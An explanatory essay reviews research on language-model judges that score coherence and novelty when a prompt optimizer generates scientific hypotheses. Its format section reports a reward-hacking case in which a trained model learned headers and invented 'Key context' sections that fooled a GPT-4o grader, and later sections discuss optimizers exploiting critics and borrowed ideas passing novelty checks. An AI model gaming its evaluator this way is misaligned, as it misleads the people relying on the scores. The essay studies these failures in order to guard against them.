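A language model with a rubric can recognize many false statements but still fail to recognize nonsense. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes tests in which OpenAI's models failed in this way. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with a plain passage: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void".

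The models rated this passage highly. Heilig tested versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 many times and found that they consistently preferred nonsense, even with reasoning switched on. His research has not yet been peer reviewed. The AFP report gives no scores or numbers of trials, so it doesn't show how large the preference was, and it includes no reply from OpenAI.

The tests don't show that the same models would call the passage coherent, because literary quality is different from coherence, and a judge of fiction might reasonably prefer strange imagery to three flat sentences. Another of Heilig's findings is closer to the hypothesis team's situation. When he added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate it, the nonsense could make the evaluation better or worse. It should have made no difference or counted against the argument.

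Vocabulary alone may not explain the high ratings. *What is Good?* (2026) found that two reasoning models' ratings of writing, from literary classics to informal online posts, were much more sensitive to structure and voice than to word choice. Heilig's extreme versions change all three at once. They drop ordinary sentence structure and adopt a grand, oracular voice, and either change could have raised the ratings. If so, a filter for rare words would miss much of the problem.

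After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT labeling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that somebody at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them, but his published examples may instead have been in the training data. In either case, a model could recognize those phrases and still prefer nonsense, and he reports that preference in models up to GPT-5.4.

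Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who took no part in the research, told AFP that it wasn't clear that people are so different. This is a fair point about human judges. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) note that controlled studies often rate model-made works above human ones, even though the works can come across as generic and hollow. In their study, readers found model-written stories kitschier than human ones once the analysis accounted for what each reader meant by "kitsch". People rating quickly may miss a fault that they would notice if asked a more specific question. But an optimizer can submit thousands of slightly different texts to a critic and keep the ones it overrates, and few human judges ever face that kind of search. Shevlin also warned that the effect leaves processes with little human oversight open to exploitation, citing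 journals that use language models to review submissions.

Heilig also worries that models will pass on such preferences as companies use them to judge each other's work during development. A less serious habit of style has already spread through training. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors* that OpenAI rewarded playful language in a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and that the reward also favored metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality. Although OpenAI changed the models' weights in this case, and Shrivastava doesn't connect it to Heilig's tests, it shows that a reward for tone can have effects well beyond the tone its designers intended.

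### Length and formatting

Judges also respond to how a text looks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* cites studies from 2023 on these biases. Zheng and colleagues cataloged biases toward answers in certain positions, longer answers and a judge's own outputs, and Wu and Aji documented a preference for style over substance. These studies tested models that are now several generations old.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, April 2026) describes a judge that accepted wrong answers because of their format, even though it had the correct answers to compare them with. Su was training the weights of small language models with GRPO, not optimizing prompts. The judge, GPT-4o, supplied one of the rewards by comparing the models' answers with reference answers from HotpotQA, a benchmark of factual questions.

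The experiment trained four models on four reward mixtures each. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B received only the HotpotQA reward. After about 400 training steps, its accuracy on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, as judged by GPT-4o, jumped from around 5% to around 95%. SimpleQA wasn't part of the training, so a team using it as a holdout would have taken the jump for a remarkable success.

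Su then checked 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training for the reference answer or its significant words. GPT-4o had marked 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% of all 150 contained the reference answer. Of those marked correct, 85% lacked it. (The post's summary says that 6.7% of the "correct" responses contained the answer, but its table shows that the figure is for all responses.) The post doesn't explain why GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct in this sample but about 95% on the training curve.

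A word match can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, so 85% may be somewhat too high. But before training, the word match marked more of the same model's answers correct than GPT-4o did, 8.0% against 5.3%. GPT-4o accepted far more answers than the word match only after the model was trained on the HotpotQA reward.

The trained model learned to write longer responses with headers, bold text, bullet points and labels such as "Final Answer". On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. It also invented "Key context" sections in 55% of its responses, compared with at most 13% in any other run. These sections add false support for the answer.

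Running GPT-4o again on the same responses barely changed the grades. Over five runs, the share of SimpleQA responses marked correct averaged 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and at least 95% of the responses got the same grade every time. The error is systematic, so averaging repeated ratings wouldn't have removed it.

To find out how much the format mattered, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to the responses of several models without changing the answers, and then had the same judge grade them again. A newer OpenAI model repeated the reformatting. The table gives the percentage of responses marked correct:

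| Version of Qwen3-4B | Benchmark | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained mostly on HotpotQA and mathematics | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained mostly on HotpotQA and mathematics | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Trained only on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
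| Trained only on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting raised the scores of the two ordinary versions by 7 to 17 points. The version with the exploit gained 10 points in one test and lost 1 to 5 in the other three, which suggests that its format was already close to what the judge favored.

This is good evidence of a bias, but its size is uncertain. A stronger model that tidies up a wrong answer might also correct it, and Su doesn't report a check for this, such as repeating the word match on the reformatted responses. The reformatting could also have changed length, headings and apparent confidence together, so the test can't separate their effects. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may give smaller bonuses for the same format.

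Su replaced the judge's long grading instructions, which included worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Su also lowered the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the judge's replies. The exploit did not recur after these changes. The simpler prompt may well be better, but Su doesn't say how many runs followed them. Only 1 run in 16 went wrong with the old judge, and at that rate 20 clean runs in a row would happen by luck about 28% of the time.

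This format emerged only after hundreds of training steps, whereas one sentence in a prompt can specify headers and a "Key context" section. Su's case doesn't show that a prompt optimizer would find that sentence. But the hypothesis team has less protection than Su had, because its critic has no reference answer to compare with the hypothesis.

### Leniency

The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, from a model family released in 2026, also gave too much weight to how orderly code looked. It rated software on a five-point scale for qualities such as readability and robustness, and human experts rated some of the same code.

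One backend service kept allocating memory without releasing it, so it would eventually crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style and naming, while the human expert gave it 1. In another program, a user interface component subscribed to events and never unsubscribed. The judge gave that program 4 overall, and the human gave it 2.

A third program had passwords or similar credentials written directly into its code. Its parsing step also caught and discarded every error, so nobody would learn when something had gone wrong. The judge gave the program 4 out of 5 and called its error handling defensive, which programmers use as praise for code that copes safely with bad input. The paper gives no human score for this program. The judge's comment addressed the error handling but misjudged its effect, so an instruction to read more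 carefully might not have helped.

These examples come from a field report on one model family, and they show that the error happens but not how often. The report also describes a judge that was too harsh. A contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon. The system under test flagged the illegal term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon.

A research hypothesis can hide errors much as that third program did. Suppose the hypothesis is that a drug improves memory, and that any trial without an improvement must have used the wrong dose. The second claim makes the text more coherent by removing every possible contradiction, but it also means that no trial can show the hypothesis is wrong. A critic that scores only how well the parts fit together could easily count this as a strength.

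### What a coherence score is good for

A coherence score is most useful for finding bad texts. A hypothesis that contradicts itself can't be entirely true, and one that changes the subject halfway through probably doesn't answer the research question. A critic can detect both faults from the text alone. The team learns much less from a high score, because many false hypotheses have neither fault.

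The hypothesis team could therefore use coherence as a minimum requirement, for example by rejecting hypotheses rated below 6 and giving no extra credit for ratings above 6. An optimizer would then gain nothing by making an already clear hypothesis sound more inevitable, but it could still use an exploit to get a muddled one past the minimum.

Before relying on the score, the team should check what changes it. Reading the critic's explanations isn't enough, since *What is Good?* found that models' stated reasons for their ratings don't always match how they actually score. A better test is to take a few good hypotheses, alter each in one way, and rate them again:

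| Alteration | What a sound coherence score should do |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | Fall |
| Insert a sentence from an unrelated hypothesis | Fall |
| Reverse one claim so that it contradicts the others | Fall |
| Add headings, bold text and extra connectives | Stay about the same |
| Repeat the main claim in different words | Stay about the same or fall |
| Replace a true premise with a false one that fits equally well | Stay about the same |

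If adding headings or repetition raises the score, the team has found an exploit before the optimizer does. The critic is measuring coherence correctly if a false premise leaves the score unchanged, but the team then needs another way to check the premises against the literature.

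## What does a novelty score reward?

The other half of the hypothesis team's proxy score is novelty, which always depends on what a work is compared with. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) use this dependence to test novelty metrics. They keep a paper the same, change the pool of earlier work, and check whether the paper's novelty score moves in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of the paper to the pool should lower its score.

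A novelty score depends on what an idea is compared with. The hypothesis that poor sleep raises blood pressure is new compared with forty earlier outputs about diet, but old compared with the medical literature. In *IDEAFix* (2026), the "novelty" and "rarity" metrics differ only in the set of ideas they use for comparison. Unless the hypothesis team gives its critic the earlier work or a search tool, the critic can only compare a hypothesis with what its model learned in training.

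### Distance from earlier texts

An embedding is the vector that a neural network assigns to a text, and an embedding space is the space that contains these vectors. While a coherence score can compare the vectors of neighboring sentences, a common novelty score compares a new text *x* with each text *a* in an archive *A* and uses the highest cosine similarity:

$$N(x)=1-\max_{a\in A}\frac{v_x\cdot v_a}{\lVert v_x\rVert\,\lVert v_a\rVert}.$$

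An exact copy of an archived text therefore scores 0. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) uses this score to compare an agent's latest attempt at a machine-learning task with its earlier attempts.

The simplest vectors have one coordinate per word, set to 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the archive contains only "Poor sleep raises blood pressure."

| New sentence | Words shared | Similarity | Novelty |
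|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep raises blood pressure. | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Poor sleep lowers blood pressure. | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Insufficient sleep elevates blood pressure. | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Inadequate slumber elevates arterial tension. | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The last two sentences only reword the archived one, yet they score higher than the sentence that contradicts it.

Neural embeddings reduce this problem because they place synonyms close together. Liu and Zhai found that when they added a paraphrase of a paper to the pool, two embedding metrics almost always lowered the paper's score. But to pass the test, the score only had to fall, not reach zero, so a reworded copy may still score higher than an exact one. *CreativeBench* (2026) scores computer programs partly by the character sequences they share. It first standardizes spacing and removes changes to comments, but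 it doesn't claim that this makes the score immune to surface edits.

Pairing unrelated fields may raise the score more than rewording does. Suppose the archive covers several fields whose vectors are at right angles, and a hypothesis that joins *k* of them gets the average of their vectors. Its similarity to each field is 1/√*k*, so its novelty is 1 − 1/√*k*, or 0.29 for two fields, 0.42 for three and 0.50 for four. Real embeddings are less tidy, but the formula doesn't measure whether the fields are relevant to each other. In its first revised prompt, the team told the model to connect two fields that researchers rarely connect. A hypothesis linking lichen growth to bond prices would follow that instruction and probably score well.

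A nearest-neighbor score can also miss ideas borrowed from several places. Liu and Zhai took a quarter of a paper's claims, reworded them, and put each one into a different earlier paper. A metric based on the smallest distance lowered its score for only 66% of the papers tested. Completely incoherent text can also get an artificially high novelty score, so *GENIE* (2026), a novelty measure for stories, discards texts below a coherence threshold.

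Distance is also a weak guide to what people find original. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.20 between distance and human ratings on creativity tests, against up to 0.81 for a language model trained on such ratings. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares research questions from published papers with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background literature. Both experts in the study usually found the published questions less obvious, even though those questions were closer to the background literature, with an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.46 in one embedding space and 0.61 against 0.59 in another.

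### A language model's opinion

A language model with a rubric can at least consider what a text claims. *NanoResearch* (2026) prompts its judge to give a rating from 1 to 10, look at the core mechanism, and penalize trivial changes such as adjusting a few settings. These instructions are sensible, but tests suggest that models often don't apply such standards the way experts do.

Sinhahajari and colleagues used language models to reconstruct the research questions behind recent computer-science papers. For 50 cases, they compared the paper's question with the best of five that GPT-5.5 had written. Two experts, who didn't know which question was which, and two model judges rated how non-obvious the questions were:

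| Evaluator | Preferred the generated question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, while agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22% to 40%. The experts said many generated questions were phrased like research gaps but were narrow and tied to the background papers. An optimizer could probably exploit this phrasing by prompting the model to begin each hypothesis with what earlier work has overlooked.

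Two experts in one discipline are a small sample. Taking the best of five attempts also gives GPT-5.5 an advantage, though a prompt optimizer gets many more.

The largest comparison with scientists is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from their papers, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. No model judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, including novelty. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons, a judge with web search picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more novel only 43% of the time, perhaps because it gave many hypotheses nearly the same rating. Embedding distance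 also performed close to chance.

These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scientists were also rating alternatives to their own hypotheses, so they weren't neutral. They rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel but were more willing to adopt them.

Even a good judge can depend heavily on its instructions. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ideas from a 2026 machine-learning conference. The researchers took highly rated papers that reviewers had praised as original, paired each with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in one attempt, and assumed that the generated idea was less novel. A computer-science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing the sources and agreed with that assumption every time, including on 25 pairs that the researchers had chosen because their strongest pairwise judge got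 them wrong.

One version of the judge's prompt included a sentence telling the judge that reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel. When the researchers deleted that sentence, GPT-5.4's verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points to below 50%. Reducing the reasoning effort usually had a much smaller effect.

A prompt optimizer normally keeps the critic's instructions fixed, so this instability wouldn't make the score jump from turn to turn. But with an equally reasonable rubric, the optimizer might have chosen a different prompt. When Sternlicht and colleagues used the judges to compare two idea generators, rewording a judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

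They also removed a warning against trivial or incremental contributions. Without it, every judge was less accurate on pairs that included generated ideas, but most judges' accuracy changed little when people had written both. The researchers suggest that generated ideas may more often be trivial combinations. The hypothesis team's rubric has no such warning, so the optimizer's lichen hypothesis is more likely to score well.

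The critic's explanations may not reveal any of this. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested language models on 1,381 ideas that experts had judged for novelty. The models gave reasons that closely resembled the experts' but often reached different verdicts.

### Searching the literature

A critic with a search tool can look for earlier work and compare it with the new idea. This fails if the search doesn't return the idea's source or the critic doesn't recognize it.

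Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 machine-generated research documents for plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with an idea generator from Stanford University. The other 14 were showpieces that developers had chosen to publish, including ten papers by the AI Scientist. Its maker, Sakana, promised to automate the entire research lifecycle for about $15 a paper, according to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025).

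The experts looked for methods that matched one or two earlier papers point by point, or that took a significant portion from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check each claim. These authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%). The figure is 36% if we also count claims for which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. The confirmed cases include three of the ten AI Scientist papers.

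One showcased Stanford proposal matched an earlier paper's method step by step, but called that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Experts in an earlier study had rated the proposal's novelty without noticing the match, probably because nobody had asked them to look for a source.

The instruction to assume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious, and the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered four of the scores by at least two points on the five-point scale. The study has no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether machines borrow more than people do. But it does show that borrowed work can pass a novelty check, because the Stanford generator already had one. That check searched the paper database Semantic Scholar and discarded only about 1% of proposals.

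To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the source paper alongside the proposal, each recognized about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, GPT-4o detected 69% and Claude 51%, so most of their misses came from the search. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies it received. Since every proposal in the test was a copy, a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

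Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured false alarms as well. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce 380 disguised versions of 95 papers and gave each checker a pool of up to 20 papers that included the source. They then removed the source, which made the disguised proposal new relative to the pool. They also tested 400 generated ideas containing at least one contribution that researchers went on to publish. The table shows four of the seven existing checks they audited, plus their own, ClaimNov:

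| Check | Disguises rejected, source in pool | Disguises rejected, source removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford generator | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 of 380 | 117 of 380 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

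The Stanford check caught every copy by rejecting nearly everything. In Gupta and Pruthi's account, however, it discarded only about 1% of proposals with an older model and a live search, so its strictness seems to depend heavily on the model and what the search returns. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) found that the AI Scientist's check failed to reach a verdict on 18 of 32 ideas and then defaulted to "not novel". A prompt could therefore raise its pass rate just by producing ideas on which the check reaches a verdict.

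ClaimNov and CoI-Agent show that a novelty check can catch disguised copies without rejecting most new ideas. Their results did not differ significantly. ClaimNov splits a proposal into claims and compares each with claims in earlier papers. But whenever there was a copy to catch, its source was already in the pool of papers, so the test is weak evidence of performance in live search, where Gupta and Pruthi found the main weakness. The test also used Sonnet 4.6 to write the disguises, generate the ideas and act as the judge.

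Together, these studies suggest that rewording an existing idea does little to raise its novelty score when a good check has access to the source. An optimizer would gain more from prompts that lead the model to draw on work the search doesn't return, perhaps because that work uses older terminology or is poorly indexed. If hypotheses from obscure sources get higher novelty ratings, the optimizer will keep the prompts that produce them, even if nobody intends it to.

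A poor search can also mislead a critic that would have been right without it. In one case from Sternlicht and colleagues, a judge had correctly described an idea as a combination of known components. It then read retrieved papers that didn't contain the whole combination and called the idea novel.

### Expert ratings before and after the work

The Stanford generator came from a study in which experts rated machine-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the comparison was unequal, because each person contributed one idea while the machine sampled extensively. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the generator wrote about 4,000 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates to leave about 200, and had a language model choose winners in five rounds of paired comparisons. A critic had therefore already selected the machine's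 ideas before the experts rated them.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ratings would hold up. They recruited 43 researchers, let each choose preferred topics, and assigned each a human or machine idea at random. The participants spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 10:

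| Ideas | Novelty before | Novelty after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (19) | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Machine (24) | 5.78 | 4.73 | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The machine ideas lost their lead on both measures, and their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The differences between the groups after execution are too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the researchers had picked ideas with lucky first ratings. A more likely explanation is that reviewers could judge a finished project on things a proposal doesn't show. The hypothesis team's critic is given even less information than a proposal contains.

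### When rewarding difference helps

Like GEPA's frontier, a reward for difference can keep a search from getting stuck on one idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an automated researcher looked for methods to reduce unwanted behavior in language models. Some runs trained a method only if a judge with web search rated it surprising enough. With this filter, the search found a better method for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than it did without the filter, and an equally good one for reducing power seeking. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but they suggest that a novelty requirement doesn't have to make results worse.

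Experiments that train model weights suggest the same conclusion. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), a small model averaged 45.6 on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning and 47.3 with four times as many training steps. A method using separate "explorer" models, which earned a bonus for unusual correct solutions, reached 48.9. Adding a novelty bonus directly to the main model's reward made the results worse. *ExTra* (2026) also rewards novelty only when the answer is correct.

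In all three cases, the search used novelty to help decide what to try and a separate measure to judge the result. The hypothesis team has no such measure and counts novelty as half of success.

Some judges with access to the literature agree with experts fairly well. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* reports that the checker from *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment* matched expert labels on 81% of 32 ideas. Its kappa was 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With so few ideas, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. Sternlicht and colleagues later ran the same checker with newer models, and even their cheapest plain prompt did better. On the set of ideas that included generated ones, Claude Opus 4.6 with no literature search scored 89 out of 100 on a measure that balances accuracy on novel and non-novel ideas.

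A judge can also agree with experts without measuring novelty. Liu and Zhai found that ratings from RAG-Novelty, a judge that reads related papers before rating a paper, had a 0.69 correlation with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When they replaced its summary of related papers with one made for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. The judge's ratings apparently reflected the paper's general quality, which reviewers also tend to reward when they score novelty.

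### Is there a direct test?

A brief search of preprints found no experiment that ran a prompt optimizer on a coherence-plus-novelty score and then checked the results independently, though one may exist. The nearest match is *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), a benchmark in which a model keeps answering the same question until an answer is too incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. It does not optimize the prompt. *E.A.R.T.H* (2025) uses a similar mixture for a different purpose, scoring variations on creative texts by their surprise, relevance and distance from the original.

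*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment* used prompt optimizers to improve a novelty judge rather than the ideas it judged. Prompts from DSPy and TextGrad did worse than a prompt with expert-labeled examples, and TextGrad failed to improve on its starting prompt. The researchers suspected that the optimizers had too few examples to work with.

Any prediction about the hypothesis team is therefore an inference from related evidence. Model judges have preferred research questions that experts found more obvious, and checks with live search missed a third to a half of deliberately disguised papers. An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring prompts would probably come to favor prompts that produce some mixture of unfamiliar vocabulary, distant pairings and borrowed work. The coherence rating might not prevent this, since a reworded copy of a published idea is likely to be as coherent as the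 original. The evidence doesn't show how soon this would happen, or how much real improvement would come first.

In a simple, direct test, the team could save the prompt at several points during optimization, generate hypotheses from each version, and give the hypotheses in random order to experts, who would search for earlier sources. If the share of confirmed copies rose along with the novelty score, the optimizer would be exploiting the critic.

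## What changes when several criteria become one number?

An optimizer compares prompts by a single number, so the hypothesis team has to combine its coherence and novelty ratings. Suppose the search has produced five prompts and, for now, that all the ratings are accurate. The last column gives evidential support, which is how well existing evidence backs the hypotheses. The team's critic doesn't rate it.

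| Prompt | What its hypotheses do | Coherence | Novelty | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extend a well-documented result to a new setting | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| B | Join distant fields in technical language | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| C | Restate the textbook | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| D | String wild guesses together | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| E | Modify a known result and cite it | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Most researchers would probably prefer E, which does reasonably well on everything.

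### Two ratings, three formulas

The team could take the mean of coherence and novelty, multiply them, or use whichever is lower:

| Prompt | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| B | **8.5** | **72** | **8** |
| C | 5.5 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| E | 7 | 48 | 6 |

These formulas score uneven prompts differently. The mean puts D level with A, because D's novelty makes up for its incoherence, while the product and the minimum put D well behind. B scores highest under all of them. It is as coherent as E and more novel, so it will beat E under any formula in which more novelty raises the score.

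A Pareto frontier doesn't require a formula for combining the ratings. It keeps every prompt that no other prompt matches or beats on both ratings. Here it keeps B, C and D, and drops A and E because B is at least as coherent as either and more novel than both. This removes two of the three well-supported prompts and keeps the two with the worst support. E is better than B only on a rating that the team never collected, so no combination of the other two ratings can show that advantage.

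### Choosing a weight

Suppose the team adds support to the rubric with weight *w* and splits the rest equally between coherence *c* and novelty *n*:

$$S=(1-w)\,\frac{c+n}{2}+w\,s.$$

E scores 7 whatever the weight *w* on support. B scores 8.5 − 6.5*w*, and C scores 5.5 + 3.5*w*. B therefore wins when *w* is below 3/13 (about 0.23), and C wins when it is above 3/7 (about 0.43). E wins in between, which includes equal weights for all three criteria. So adding the missing criterion isn't enough if its weight is wrong. The team gets B's unsupported speculation if the weight is too low and C's textbook material if it is too high.

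Now suppose the critic is impressed by B's technical language and rates its support as 5 instead of 2. B's score becomes 8.5 − 3.5*w*:

| Weight on support | Winner with accurate ratings | Winner when B's support is overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | B | B |
| 0.23 to 0.43 | E | B |
| Above 0.43 | C | C |

At a weight of exactly 3/7, B, C and E all score 7, and at every other weight B or C scores higher than E. A single three-point error has removed the range of weights at which E would have won, so the team can't fix the problem by adjusting the weight.

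Of the other formulas, this error changes the winner under the product but not under the minimum. With accurate ratings, E has the highest product of the three ratings, 336, and B has 144. The overrating raises B's product to 360, so B wins. E still has the highest minimum, because its lowest rating is 6 and B's is now 5. But the minimum would also fail if the critic rated B's support above 6.

The weights can be based on data. In *A Unified Evaluation-Instructed Framework for Query-Dependent Prompt Optimization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed eight metrics for 11,530 prompts and kept four that helped to predict whether a prompt would lead a model to the right answer more than half the time. The four did not include a model's ratings of the prompts' clarity, coherence and specificity. One of the four measures how likely the model is to produce the correct answer, so its predictive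 value is unsurprising. The hypothesis team has no correct answers, but it could ask researchers to judge a sample of hypotheses and check which ratings predict those judgments.

### Setting a minimum instead

The team could also require a support rating of at least 6 and choose the prompt with the best mean of coherence and novelty among those that pass. A, C and E pass, and E has the best mean. Any minimum above 2 and up to 7 gives the same result. With a minimum between 7 and 8, the team would choose A, which no value of *w* would have selected, and with a higher minimum it would choose C.

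A minimum of 6 also rejects B when the critic overrates it at 5, but a minimum of 4 lets it through. With a minimum, an error matters only if it moves a prompt from one side to the other, whereas in a weighted sum every error changes the score. As with a minimum for coherence, a prompt gets no credit for exceeding the minimum, and an optimizer could still exploit the critic's errors to get weak evidence past it.

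A prompt can also pass a threshold by chance. Suppose the team accepts a prompt only if at most 5% of its hypotheses have no support at all, and tests each prompt on 20 questions. A prompt whose true rate is 10% passes if it produces at most one such hypothesis, which happens 39% of the time. If the optimizer tries ten such prompts and their results are independent, at least one will pass more than 99% of the time.

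*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) optimizes prompts that screen out unsafe requests. It looks for the prompt that lets through the most harmless traffic while keeping risk below a set limit. Because a finite sample can't prove that a prompt meets the limit, the selection procedure must have at least a stated probability of choosing one that does.

### What happens to a criterion nobody scores?

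The five prompts are fixed, but an optimizer keeps writing new ones. If nobody scores support, will support fail to improve, or will it get worse?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this question in a mathematical model. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. A machine maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes share a budget, so once it is used up, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

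Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the optimization couldn't have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, no value can fall below 0, and the optimizer always treats the two attributes in each pair alike:

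| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade helps at first because revenue and engagement are scarce and easy to increase. Past the halfway point, each gain in the proxy does more harm than good. The designers end up worse off than when they started, even though the proxy measured its two attributes perfectly.

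The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce the first condition. The result then holds for any choice of omitted attributes and any algorithm that reaches the proxy's maximum.

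The hypothesis team meets these assumptions only in part. Novelty and support probably compete, since an idea nobody has studied has little direct evidence. But a poor starting prompt may leave room to improve every criterion, and a prompt optimizer usually stops long before reaching the best possible score. A rating from 0 to 10 also limits how far measured support can fall. So the theorem gives a reason to expect support to decline eventually, but it doesn't predict when or by how much.

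Some evidence suggests the same effect occurs in prompts. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that optimizing for a metric that accounted for safety reduced the risk of harmful answers, while optimizing for metrics that left safety out increased it.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze is to have the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But someone then has to identify and measure those attributes, and a team that can do that could put them in the rubric.

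The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the work proceeds, so that at each stage it contains the attributes that add the most value per unit of the budget. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until all four values reach 5, at which point the designers should stop. This is guaranteed to work only if the steps are small and the machine never wastes resources. If the machine might waste resources, the only policy safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

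A team can also look for missing criteria before it starts. *LCO* (2026), a method for making language-model agents safer, prompts a model to act as a safety expert and list three to five constraints that the stated goal leaves out. The hypothesis team could do the same with its rubric. The model's list might well include evidential support, but it could omit criteria that only a specialist would think of.

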